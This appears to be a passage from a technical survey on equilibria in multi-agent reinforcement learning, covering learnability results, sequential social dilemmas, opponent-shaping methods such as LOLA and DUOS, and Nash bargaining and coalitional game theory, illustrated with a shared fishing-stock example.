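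The proof relies on such a sequence containing few policies. Suppose the agents play a matrix game many times within one episode, and the device draws one of T lists of policies at the start. An agent that ignores its recommendations can work out which list the others are following by watching their actions for roughly log T steps, which is a short time unless T is enormous. From then on, it can predict the others' action probabilities and respond optimally. If no agent can gain this way, play must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game at some step. An efficient way to find low-regret sequences would therefore solve the problem of finding Nash equilibria of matrix games, a PPAD-hard problem.

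This result does not apply to V-learning, because its assembled policy mixes far more lists than there were training episodes. Foster and colleagues represent the policy as a mixture of up to K^(KHS+1) lists, which is 100⁴⁰¹ for 100 episodes with two states and two steps. With a shared seed, the agents can also avoid the difficulty with regret. They can train for the first T^(2/3) episodes and play the assembled policy for the rest, which keeps total regret at about T^(2/3). Out of a million episodes, they would train for 10,000.

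Another option is to compare the agent only with policies that ignore the past. Foster and colleagues cite a 2022 algorithm that achieves low regret in this weaker sense. They also give a two-step game in which these policies do worse than one that uses the past. The opponent picks one of two actions at random in the first step and repeats it in the second. The agent earns ½ in the first step if the opponent picks action 1, and ½ in the second step if it matches the opponent's action. Every policy that ignores the past earns ½ on average. An agent that uses its first reward to infer the opponent's action earns ¾ on average.

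### Results from 2026

In discounted games, the hardness result of Yorulmaz and colleagues leaves room for algorithms that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential, and they provide one. Their agents never see each other's policies, rewards, values or random bits. With H steps per episode, the error after T episodes is at most proportional to

T^(−3/(3H+1)),

even against deviations that use the whole history. This is slow for long games: with ten steps, halving the bound takes about 1,300 times as many episodes. Discounting helps because the agents can ignore rewards beyond a cutoff. The resulting algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows only slowly, like a power of a logarithm, as the problem gets larger. The basic version assumes that after each episode an agent learns the exact value of each of its actions. A second version uses only the agent's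 own experience, but requires an assumption that play reaches the relevant states often enough.

In *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, D'Andrea and Light (2026) introduce the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium to describe the long-run behaviour of ordinary learning algorithms, even if the policies never converge. It is a probability distribution over pairs of a state and a list of stationary policies. Each agent sees the state but not which list is in use. In equilibrium, no agent can gain in any state that occurs by switching to a fixed action for the current step before seeing its recommendation, given that everyone follows the list afterwards.

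Agents approach this set if they have low regret at each state and accurately estimate how much value the current joint policy yields afterward. D'Andrea and Light prove that two standard types of algorithm do both. In an actor-critic method, each agent learns values and adjusts its policy during one continuous run, while observing the joint actions. This requires that random play can reach any state from any other. In a policy-gradient method, each agent adjusts its action probabilities after each episode in the direction that seems to raise its own value. The average violation of the equilibrium condition then shrinks at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the number of episodes.

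A Markov Bayes equilibrium permits more behaviour than a stationary equilibrium. In one of D'Andrea and Light's examples, two players can invest to improve the state, and each wants to invest only if the other probably won't. The stationary equilibria have investment probabilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) in the poor state. A Markov Bayes equilibrium can also average (⅓, ⅓) by switching between (⅔, 0) and (0, ⅔). The set of Markov Bayes equilibria can't be made smaller without further assumptions, because for each one there are algorithms that perform both tasks and converge to it.

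At the original shared stock, however, only mutual taking satisfies the condition. For any pair of stationary policies, taking once raises an agent's immediate reward by more than it lowers its later value, so an agent that sometimes restrains would gain by switching to taking. Agents that use either algorithm and respond only to the current state therefore end up with about 5.26 each.

D'Andrea and Light also obtain a stronger result for large populations in which each agent has only a small effect on the next state, as in a fishery with many small boats. The agents' average behaviour is then close to a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the number of agents. Such equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute in general, but the structure of these games makes the problem manageable.

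None of these results favours a good equilibrium over a bad one. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) is designed to choose among correlated equilibria during training. A central neural network takes all agents' observations and actions as input and predicts each agent's regret, which is how much it would have gained by switching to each of its other actions. Training then maximizes welfare subject to a limit on regret. If an agent's predicted regret exceeds the limit, its penalty rises until the policies change. The method turns the penalty off for an initial period so that agents can explore, since the network can't estimate regret for actions they have never tried.

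In the game with tangling nets, such a method could be used to find something like the device that gave each agent 22.4. At the original shared stock, it could find only mutual taking, which is also the only stationary correlated equilibrium. The convergence theorem that Lee and colleagues cite covers repeated games with exact regrets, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network's estimates will lead to an equilibrium in a Markov game. The method also needs someone who can train all the agents together, which is unlikely if they belong to competitors.

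### Markov potential games

Independent learners have much stronger guarantees in Markov potential games. In such a game, a single function Φ, the potential, tracks every agent's gain from changing its own policy:

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i, every state s and all stationary policies. Common-reward games are the simplest example, with Φ equal to the shared value. The agents' values may also differ, as long as each agent's *changes* in value match those in Φ.

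When each agent takes a small step that raises its own value, the agents together increase Φ. They don't need to know this or communicate. D'Andrea and Light credit Leonardos et al. (2022) and Ding et al. (2022) with proving that policy-gradient methods converge globally in these games. The agents reach a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies without a shared seed.

The definition excludes every game that has no equilibrium in deterministic stationary policies. Suppose agents with deterministic policies take turns switching to another deterministic policy that is better from some state and worse from none. Each switch raises Φ in some state and lowers it in none, so the agents never return to an earlier combination of policies. There are finitely many combinations, so they eventually reach one where no agent can improve. The boat game and rock, paper, scissors have no such combination,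 so neither game has a potential.

The shared stock isn't a Markov potential game either. Consider four policy changes that bring both agents back to where they started:

| Change | Gain to the agent that changes |
|---|---|
| agent 1 goes from never taking to always taking; agent 2 never takes | 4.48 |
| agent 2 goes from never taking to taking half the time; agent 1 always takes | 2.99 |
| agent 1 goes back to never taking; agent 2 takes half the time | −5.67 |
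| agent 2 goes back to never taking; agent 1 never takes | −2.65 |

These gains add up to −0.85, so the game has no potential. If it had one, they would add up to zero, because Φ would return to its original value. If the stock could never run out, the four gains would be 20, 5, −15 and −10, which add up to zero, and the game would have a potential. A social dilemma can therefore lose its potential just because the agents' actions affect the next state.

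Agents can converge to a poor outcome even when the game has a potential function. If the stock never runs out, mutual taking is still the only stationary equilibrium, so the agents would converge to 10 each and miss the 30 available from restraint.

### Which equilibria agents can learn

| What agents can reach | Games | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | two-player zero-sum, known last step | V-learning, no shared seed |
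| Nash, stationary | Markov potential games | policy gradients, no shared seed |
| correlated or coarse correlated | any, known last step | V-learning and a shared seed after training |
| coarse correlated | any, discounted | quasi-polynomial time, no shared randomness |
| Markov Bayes coarse correlated | any, discounted | low regret at each state and accurate values |

The PPAD results make it unlikely that any algorithm can efficiently learn Nash or stationary coarse correlated equilibria in all general-sum games. The guarantees in the table also assume that agents keep a separate estimate for each state, which is impossible in most environments where researchers train neural networks.

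The outcome also depends on what the designer includes in the state. If the state also records what both agents did the last time the shared stock was Full, a stationary policy can restrain if both agents restrained that time and take otherwise, which reproduces the trigger policy. At γ = 0.9, mutual restraint becomes a stationary equilibrium, but mutual taking is still one. Both satisfy D'Andrea and Light's condition, so their theorem no longer predicts which of the two the agents will learn.

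## What trained agents do when their interests partly conflict

Theory often doesn't settle which of several equilibria learners will reach, so researchers have trained agents in games with partly conflicting interests to see what they do.

Agents can end up with a poor outcome for three reasons. Their incentives may favour it, as in the original shared-stock example, where an agent that responds only to the current state always gains by taking. They may fail to learn a policy that would earn them more. Or the game may have several equilibria, and the agents settle on a bad one or aim for different ones. The equilibrium check described earlier partly separates these causes. If an agent could still gain while the others' policies stay fixed, the agents haven't finished learning. If none could, they are at an equilibrium, and the cause depends on whether the game has a better one.

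### The test games

The simplest test is the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. A common version has the same rewards as the shared stock when it is Full, where cooperating corresponds to restraining and defecting to taking. The rewards never change, so the only useful state is a memory of earlier rounds.

In Harvest and Cleanup, agents move around a grid and collect apples. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. Each agent wants to pick apples before the others do, but if everyone picks quickly, regrowth slows. (*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021) uses the name Gathering for this game, which is also the name of a different game described below.) In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps an agent away from the apples, so each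 agent would rather leave it to the others. Harvest tests whether agents hold back from a shared resource, while Cleanup tests whether they will do unrewarded work to maintain one. Cleanup also poses a coordination problem, because even agents that all want a clean river have to settle who cleans it.

In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins. An agent earns a reward for any coin it picks up, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour also reduces the other agent's reward. Both do better if each collects only coins of its own colour.

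### When a Markov game is a social dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each action is either cooperative or not. Picking a single apple in Harvest is neither, so Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, apply the terms to whole policies. They take a cooperative and a defecting policy and compute four values:

- R, for each agent when both cooperate;
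- P, for each agent when both defect;
- T, for a defector whose partner cooperates;
- S, for a cooperator whose partner defects.

A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from some state, R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and agents also have a reason to defect. That reason can be greed (T > R), where exploiting a cooperator yields more than cooperating with it, fear (P > S), where defecting against a defector yields more than cooperating with it, or both.

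With "always restrain" and "always take" as the two policies, the three versions of the shared stock give three different dilemmas:

| Version of the stock | R | P | T | S | Reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 30 | 5.26 | 34.5 | 0 | greed and fear |
| slowly recovering | 30 | 3.8 | 27.5 | 0 | fear |
| tangling nets | 30 | −10.5 | 34.5 | 0 | greed |

The first pattern is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the incentive itself prevents restraint. The second is a Stag Hunt, in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium, so agents that miss it have failed to coordinate. The third is Chicken, in which each agent would like to take while the other holds back. The original stock and the slowly recovering one have identical rewards in every state. Only the speed of recovery makes one a Prisoner's Dilemma and the other a Stag Hunt.

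### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in two games. In Gathering, collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and the apple reappears after a fixed delay. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily remove an agent from the game. Firing gives no reward, but an agent that is alone on the map gets all the apples. Each agent learned by deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

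After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or if a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. The researchers then labeled the peaceful policies cooperative and the aggressive ones defecting, and played them against each other to estimate the payoffs R, P, S and T. Most of the settings that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

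In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a capture earns a larger reward if both are close to it. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when the partner could be further away and still count. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner. Depending on the settings, Wolfpack produced all three types of dilemma.

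Larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival with a beam takes more skill than picking apples, whereas in Wolfpack, hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. Some agents in Gathering were therefore peaceful because they had failed to learn how to defect, and more capable agents would have been more aggressive. A payoff matrix can't show this difference because it doesn't include how hard a policy is to learn.

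More patient agents also defected more in both games, although patience helps sustain cooperation in the folk theorem. The theorem relies on policies that punish past behaviour, but these networks received only the current view of the grid. In Gathering, patience probably made it worthwhile to spend time removing the rival in order to collect apples later.

Agents with a memory can still learn to defect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents that could see the last round of an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. When each agent simply followed the gradient of its own value, both learned to defect with high probability. Yet cooperation can be an equilibrium with this much memory. If both agents play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last action, neither has a lasting incentive to defect. The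 trained agents had instead reached an equilibrium that was worse for both of them.

### Learning that takes the other learner into account

Foerster and colleagues proposed a method called LOLA, after the paper's title, in which an agent also considers how its policy will change what the other agent learns. This is known as opponent shaping. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and write ∇₁ and ∇₂ for gradients with respect to them. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁, treating the other agent as fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximizes its value after the other agent has taken one naive learning step of size η. This gives the update

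θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · [ ∇₁V₁ + η · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ ],

where δ is agent 1's own step size. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 will learn.

For example, suppose that the shared stock never runs out and only the average reward per step matters. Agent 1 restrains with probability c if agent 2 restrained on the previous step, and with probability d if agent 2 took. Agent 2 restrains with probability q regardless of what happened before. All three probabilities start at ½.

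A naive agent 1 would lower both c and d, because taking always earns more in the current step. But agent 1's average reward rises by 3.5 per unit of q, so it would benefit if agent 2 learned to restrain. Agent 2's gradient is −1.5, which means it is about to learn to take. Raising c increases this gradient by 3 per unit, and raising d lowers it by 4 per unit. With η = 0.1, the two methods give:

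| Agent 1's probability of restraining | Naive gradient | LOLA gradient |
|---|---|---|
| after agent 2 restrained (c) | −0.75 | −0.75 + 0.1 · 3.5 · 3 = 0.30 |
| after agent 2 took (d) | −0.75 | −0.75 − 0.1 · 3.5 · 4 = −2.15 |

The LOLA agent moves toward tit-for-tat. In the experiments with the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists three weaknesses of LOLA: it assumes that the agent knows the other's learning rule, it needs second derivatives that are hard to estimate accurately, and it looks only one learning step ahead. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) points out that the method is also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each assumes that the other is a naive learner.

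Later methods avoid some of these problems. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which works with more than two agents. If an agent's recent results have been better than expected, the method reinforces actions that are good for the other agents, and if its results have been worse, the method reinforces actions that are bad for them.

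### Shaping without seeing inside the other agent

An agent can learn from experience how its behaviour changes other agents, instead of calculating their next update. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats a long series of games as a single episode, during which the other agents keep updating their policies. The learner maximises its total reward over the series, so ordinary reinforcement learning can discover which actions teach the others to cooperate. If the others learn from batches of B games, a single action changes their update by only about 1/B. The method therefore sums these effects over the batch, because averaging them would make them vanish in large batches.

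Meulemans and colleagues also explain why shaping can lead to cooperation between selfish agents. A shaper does best against a naive learner by extorting it, making cooperation worthwhile for the learner but keeping most of the gains. When two shapers meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and both learn to cooperate.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect without building shaping into the method. Their agents were small recurrent networks that could use the full history of a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed opponent whose probabilities of cooperating after each outcome were drawn at random. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

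The learners came to cooperate with each other, in experiments with ten random seeds and two different learning algorithms. They defected if they trained only against each other, or if they learned the opponent's identity at the start. Weis and colleagues traced the effect in stages:

1. Training against varied fixed opponents taught an agent to work out its opponent's policy during a game and adapt to it.
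2. The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to exploit its partner's tendency to adapt. With one of the algorithms it earned about 1.25 per round, when mutual cooperation paid 1.
3. Two such exploiters then trained against each other and moved toward cooperation.

The third stage was reliable with only one of the two algorithms. With the other, some pairs cooperated at first and later fell back to mutual defection, depending on the random seed. By backward induction, perfect reasoners would never cooperate in a game with a fixed length of 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for networks of this size to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might learn to exploit the last rounds.

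The paper suggests the result should extend to language models, which also adapt to what they see in a conversation and have learned from many kinds of behaviour. But its networks had 128 hidden units and chose between two actions, so this is an extrapolation.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a learning rule. In matrix games, their method, DUOS, uses a neural network that takes an agent's actions, observations and rewards from each 20-round match as input. It outputs how much to change the agent's probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of a round. The agent never sees the other agent's policy, rewards or learning rule. They trained the network on series of 100 matches against copies of itself, naive learners and fixed strategies, and later against agents that had learned to exploit it.

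In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS and a naive learner both began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. This result depended on how DUOS changed its policy between matches. When the researchers replayed each series with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onward, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 per cent of rounds. Shaping can therefore leave the other agent worse off. If an agent at the original shared stock always took and taught its partner always to restrain, the two would earn 34.5 in total instead of 60.

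Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds overall and 99.8 per cent at the end. However, training against copies credited each agent with the average of the two agents' values. That part of the training was a common-reward game, so the result doesn't show that purely selfish training leads copies to cooperate.

DUOS also had the highest average score in a tournament of five games, 0.815 on a scale where 1 is the best entrant in each game and 0 the worst. The runner-up scored 0.713 and the naive learner 0.391. It did less well in games that required coordination or more complex behaviour. In Chicken, it refused to yield to two other shaping methods that also refused to yield, and they mostly crashed. In the Coin Game, it used a simpler rule that could only rescale an ordinary learning step, and it learned to leave the step almost unchanged. It came third of five there and didn't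 shape its opponents.

### Aligning a partner's incentives

An agent can also use a fixed policy to influence a partner that is learning. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that force a linear relationship between the two agents' payoffs, whatever the partner does. If the policy forces the payoffs to be equal, the partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the other agent's too.

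Tit-for-tat comes close to this at the shared stock. Suppose agent 1 restrains the first time the stock is Full, and each later time copies what agent 2 did the last time it was Full. Agent 2 can gain a lead of 5 by taking alone, but it can't do so again until it has restrained while agent 1 takes, so it never finishes more than 5 ahead. Against this policy, agent 2 gets 9.5 if it always takes, about 18.6 if it alternates between taking and restraining, and 30 if it always restrains.

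Their theorem gives a general condition. Let V̄ᵢ = (1 − γ)Vᵢ be agent i's average payoff per step, and suppose that agent 1 wants to enforce x · V̄₁ + y · V̄₂ + z = 0. For equal payoffs, x = 1, y = −1 and z = 0. It is enough to find a policy for agent 1 and a function ψ of the state and agent 1's action such that, for every state s and joint action a,

x · r₁(s, a) + y · r₂(s, a) + z = ψ(s, a₁) − γ · E[ψ(s′, a₁′)] − (1 − γ) · E[ψ(s⁰, a₁⁰)].

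Here s′ and a₁′ are the next state and agent 1's next action, and s⁰ and a₁⁰ are the first ones. In the discounted sum over all steps, the second term on the right cancels the first term of the following step, and the last term cancels what is left from the first step. The right side then adds up to zero for any behaviour by agent 2, so the left side does too. The theorem therefore lets an agent check a condition from one step to the next instead of over whole runs of play.

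The agent, which McAvoy and colleagues call an enforcer, represents its policy and ψ with neural networks and adjusts both to reduce the difference between the two sides, which it can do against partners that act at random. After the enforcer played the Prisoner's Dilemma against 100 random partners, nearly all the payoff pairs that any partner could reach lay close to a line from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. It had in effect rediscovered tit-for-tat. In a game with three levels of cooperation, it gave its partner a reason to choose the middle level, which was best for both.

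One of the paper's experiments shows that agents can fail to learn to cooperate even when the incentives favor it. Each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma was followed by several steps with no rewards, and the enforcer's partner used a standard policy-gradient method. In 100 runs, some pairs quickly reached mutual cooperation and others made little progress. In an unsuccessful run that the paper examines, the enforcer had already made cooperation the partner's best choice, but the partner's learning method failed to find it.

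An enforcer has to keep its policy even when another policy would earn it more against the current partner. The approach also depends on the partner pursuing its own reward. McAvoy and colleagues tested it only with two agents in games with few states, and some payoff relationships can't be enforced. McAvoy and colleagues favour equal payoffs partly because two agents that try to extort each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma end up defecting. This is consistent with the results of Weis and colleagues, whose extorting agents kept learning and could move away from extortion.

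### Agents trained apart

Two companies might train their agents separately, so that the agents first interact once they are in use. Stastny and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied such agents in games where both sides gain from agreeing but prefer different agreements.

Suppose that two agents can fish only if they follow the same timetable. Timetable A gives agent 1 a payoff of 5 and agent 2 a payoff of 2. Timetable B gives each agent 3, and if they follow different timetables, both get 0. A has the higher total, but B is better for the worse-off agent. If one company trains its agent to maximize the total and the other trains its agent to maximize the lower payoff, the agents follow different timetables and get nothing. Both aims are impartial, because neither favours an agent for being agent 1 or agent 2. Stastny and colleagues call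 this conflict between aims normative disagreement. It is less of a problem in symmetric games, where agents can toss a shared coin to decide whose preferred option to use.

One study tested LOLA and a form of tit-for-tat that learns one policy to maximize a chosen measure of welfare and another to punish defection. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. In two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared an idea of a good outcome, and much worse if they didn't. In an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook each other's impartial policies for defection and punished them. More training with the same partners wouldn't have helped, because each agent had already learned to cooperate with the partner it trained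 with.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of acceptable welfare measures. If its partner seems to be following another measure in the set, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the measures. This improved cooperation considerably, even when only one of the two agents was flexible.

But flexible agents are easier to exploit. If agent 1 accepts either timetable and agent 2 accepts only B, they will end up on B, and agent 1 will get 3 when it could have had 5. The companies therefore face a game of Chicken when they design their agents. Each does best with a stubborn agent if the other's is flexible, but two stubborn agents with different timetables get nothing.

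## Cooperative game models and binding agreements

The two companies could sign an enforceable contract to keep their agents on the same timetable. Cooperative game models describe situations where such contracts are possible. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a seminar held when Nash received the Nobel prize in economics, John Harsanyi credits Nash with distinguishing cooperative from non-cooperative games. Players in a cooperative game can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, so they can fully commit themselves to particular strategies, while players in a non-cooperative game can't.

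In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) uses the word "cooperative" because the two individuals can discuss their situation and settle on a joint plan, "an agreement that should be assumed to be enforceable". This assumption concerns only what the individuals can do, so both may be entirely selfish.

Some game theorists don't use outside enforcement to distinguish cooperative from non-cooperative games. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, objects that non-cooperative games need it too, since something has to ensure that two players who defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma get the payoffs in the table. He prefers to define cooperative theory by its input, a list of the payoffs that each group of players can reach, with no description of their moves. But enforcing the rules of a game is different from enforcing whatever the players agree on while they play it.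 In the shared-stock example, enforcing the players' agreements raises each agent's payoff by about 25.

### Two meanings of "cooperative"

In machine learning, "cooperative" usually means that all agents receive the same reward. Wang (2024), in *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls this setting a global reward game. Whether agents share a reward and whether their agreements bind are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

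| | Agreements don't bind | Agreements bind |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward for all | warehouse robots rewarded for total deliveries, each choosing its own route | the same robots on a joint schedule that none of them can leave |
| Separate rewards | the shared stock as described so far | two fishing companies whose catch limits a court enforces |

When agents share a reward, binding agreements add little. The agents only have to coordinate, and communication is enough for that, since no agent can gain by lowering a reward it also receives. When rewards are separate, an agent may gain by breaking an agreement, so enforcement can change the outcome.

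Wang's thesis combines the two meanings of "cooperative" by applying the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory for dividing joint gains, to agents with a common reward. These agents have nothing to divide, so the thesis uses the formula to estimate how much each one contributed to the reward. Training can then reinforce the behaviour that helped.

### The bargaining problem

A bargaining problem for two agents consists of a set U of payoff pairs (u₁, u₂) that they can reach by agreement, and a disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂), the payoffs they receive if they fail to agree. The agents can also agree to a lottery between two outcomes, which makes U convex. At least one pair in U is better than d for both agents.

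Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* idealizes the two bargainers as highly rational and able to compare their own desires accurately. Even so, many agreements are usually efficient and better for both than no agreement, and Serrano notes that earlier economists considered the outcome indeterminate. Nash, who began this work as an undergraduate, listed four properties that a solution should have:

- Efficiency: no other feasible agreement is better for one agent without being worse for the other.
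- Symmetry: if swapping the two agents leaves U and d unchanged, both get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of an agent's payoff doesn't change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing other agreements from U doesn't change the solution, as long as d stays the same.

Only one rule has all four properties. It selects the pair in U, at least as good as d for both agents, that maximizes

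(u₁ − d₁) · (u₂ − d₂).

To see why, we can use scale invariance to measure each payoff from the disagreement point, in units that turn the pair with the largest product into (1, 1). No feasible pair can then have a sum above 2, because a lottery that gave such a pair a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have expected payoffs with a product above 1. So U fits inside a larger symmetric set whose upper edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. The solution for that larger set must be (1, 1) by symmetry and efficiency, and by the last property it stays (1, 1) when the extra pairs are removed to leave U.

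We can apply the formula to the two timetables. Timetable A gives the agents 5 and 2, timetable B gives each 3, and disagreement gives both 0. A lottery that picks A with probability p, and B otherwise, gives agent 1 an expected payoff of 3 + 2p and agent 2 an expected payoff of 3 − p. The product of these expected payoffs is largest at p = 3/4, where they are 4.5 and 2.25.

Maximizing the total or the lower payoff, as the two companies did, requires comparing one agent's payoff with the other's. If we measured agent 2's payoff in units half the size, A would give 5 and 4 and B would give 3 and 6, so both would total 9 and A would lose its advantage. Nash's solution is the same lottery with either unit, which is useful when two companies have no common unit for what their agents achieve.

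Independence of irrelevant alternatives can be disputed. Serrano describes how Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it in 1975 with the requirement that an agent never lose when new agreements become available that leave the other agent's highest possible payoff unchanged. Their solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could gain. For the timetables, it picks A with probability 6/11, which gives the agents expected payoffs of about 4.1 and 2.5. Two companies willing to sign a contract can therefore still disagree about which bargaining solution it should follow.

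### Dividing the shared stock

Suppose that the agents at the shared stock can transfer reward to each other one for one, for instance by handing over fish. Let W be the highest total value they can reach together. They can then divide W in any way, and the product of their two gains is largest when the gains are equal. Agent 1 therefore gets

u₁ = d₁ + ½ · (W − d₁ − d₂),

and agent 2's payoff has the same form.

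When play starts from Full, W is 60, which the agents reach by always restraining. If both would always take after talks broke down, the disagreement point is 5.26 each. An agreement then gains them 49.5 in total, or 24.7 each, so each ends up with 30. Mutual restraint already gives each agent this amount, so neither has to pay the other.

If agent 1 has a better boat and gets 3 instead of 1 when both take, its disagreement value rises to 3 / 0.19, or about 15.79, while agent 2's stays at 5.26. The total gain from agreeing falls to 38.95, and each agent gets half of it, so agent 1 ends up with about 35.26 and agent 2 with about 24.74. Both agents still restrain at every step, so agent 1 never uses the better boat, but its higher disagreement value means that agent 2 now transfers about 0.53 to agent 1 at each step.

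This depends on the transfers. Without them, the only way to favour agent 1 is to let it sometimes take alone, and agent 2 then loses about 6.7 for every 1 that agent 1 gains. The product formula therefore gives mutual restraint with 30 each, as it would if the boats were equal.

### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

In these examples, we assumed that both agents would take if talks failed. That assumption is less obvious in the variant where nets tangle, which has three stationary equilibria. If failed talks led to the equilibrium where only agent 1 takes, the disagreement values would be 34.5 and 0, and agent 1 would get 47.2 of the 60. If they led to the symmetric equilibrium, each agent would get 30.

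Nash's 1953 model makes the disagreement point depend on the agents' own choices. First, each agent announces a threat, the policy that it will follow if talks fail, and commits to it. Then they bargain, with the values of these two policies as the disagreement point. With transfers, the formula above can be rewritten as

u₁ = ½ · W + ½ · (d₁ − d₂) and u₂ = ½ · W − ½ · (d₁ − d₂).

How the agents split W depends only on the difference between their disagreement values, agent 1's minus agent 2's. Agent 1 wants a threat that makes this difference large, and agent 2 wants one that makes it small, so choosing threats is a zero-sum game. If D is the value of that game, agent 1 gets ½W + ½D and agent 2 gets ½W − ½D.

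Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, give an example in which player 1 chooses the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 5 | 2, 4 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Player 1 always gets less from Down than from Up, so in equilibrium it plays Up and the payoffs are 1 and 5. But if player 1 can commit to Down as a threat, it can hold the difference between its payoff and player 2's at 0. The highest total is 6, so each player gets 3, and player 2 has to make a side payment. A threat is worth less when it does more harm to the player who carries it out. If Down followed by Left gave player 1 a payoff of −1 instead of 0, the best difference it could guarantee would be −1, and the players would get 2.5 and 3.5.

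When the nets tangle and each agent gets −2 if both take, the zero-sum game of threats is symmetric, so D = 0 and each agent gets 30. We no longer have to choose among the three equilibria.

If agent 2's nets are more fragile, however, so that mutual taking gives agent 1 −2 and agent 2 −6, both agents do best by threatening to take. Carrying out the threats would put agent 1 ahead by 4 every time the stock is Full, so D is 4 / 0.19, or about 21.1, and the agents get 40.5 and 19.5. If they carried out the threats, they would end up with −10.5 and −31.6, although either could get 0 by restraining. Agent 2 still benefits from its threat, because committing to restraint would have raised D to 34.5 and left it with only 12.8.

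The result therefore depends on irrevocable threats as much as on enforceable agreements. If agent 2 could change its mind after talks failed, agent 1 would know that agent 2 would choose restraint, and the threat would have no effect.

### Three or more agents

With more than two agents, some may do better by making an agreement that leaves the others out. A coalitional game describes this with a function v, where v(S) is the total payoff that the group S, called a coalition, can obtain for its members.

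For example, suppose three agents each run a fishing boat from a harbour that agent 1 owns. No agent can earn anything alone, and agents 2 and 3 earn nothing together because they have no harbour. Agent 1 and one other agent can earn 12 together, and all three can earn 30.

The core is the set of divisions x = (x₁, …, xₙ) of the full total v(N) that no coalition can improve on by leaving:

Σ xᵢ ≥ v(S) for every coalition S, where the sum runs over the members of S.

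In the harbour example, the core contains (30, 0, 0), where agent 1 gets everything, and (0, 15, 15), where it gets nothing. Serrano mentions the core as evidence that cooperative game theory isn't simply a theory of fairness. The core can also be empty. If any two of the three agents could earn 24 together, each pair would have to receive at least 24. Adding up these three conditions counts every agent twice, so the total would have to be at least 36, but it is only 30.

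The Shapley value always gives exactly one division. Imagine that the agents join one at a time, in random order, and that each receives what it adds to the total when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this amount over all n! orders:

φᵢ = (1 / n!) · Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ],

where P is the set of agents that join before i in a given order. In the harbour example, agent 1 adds 0 if it joins first, 12 if it joins second and 30 if it joins last, so its value is 14. Each of the others gets 8. Shapley proved that four simple properties single out this rule.

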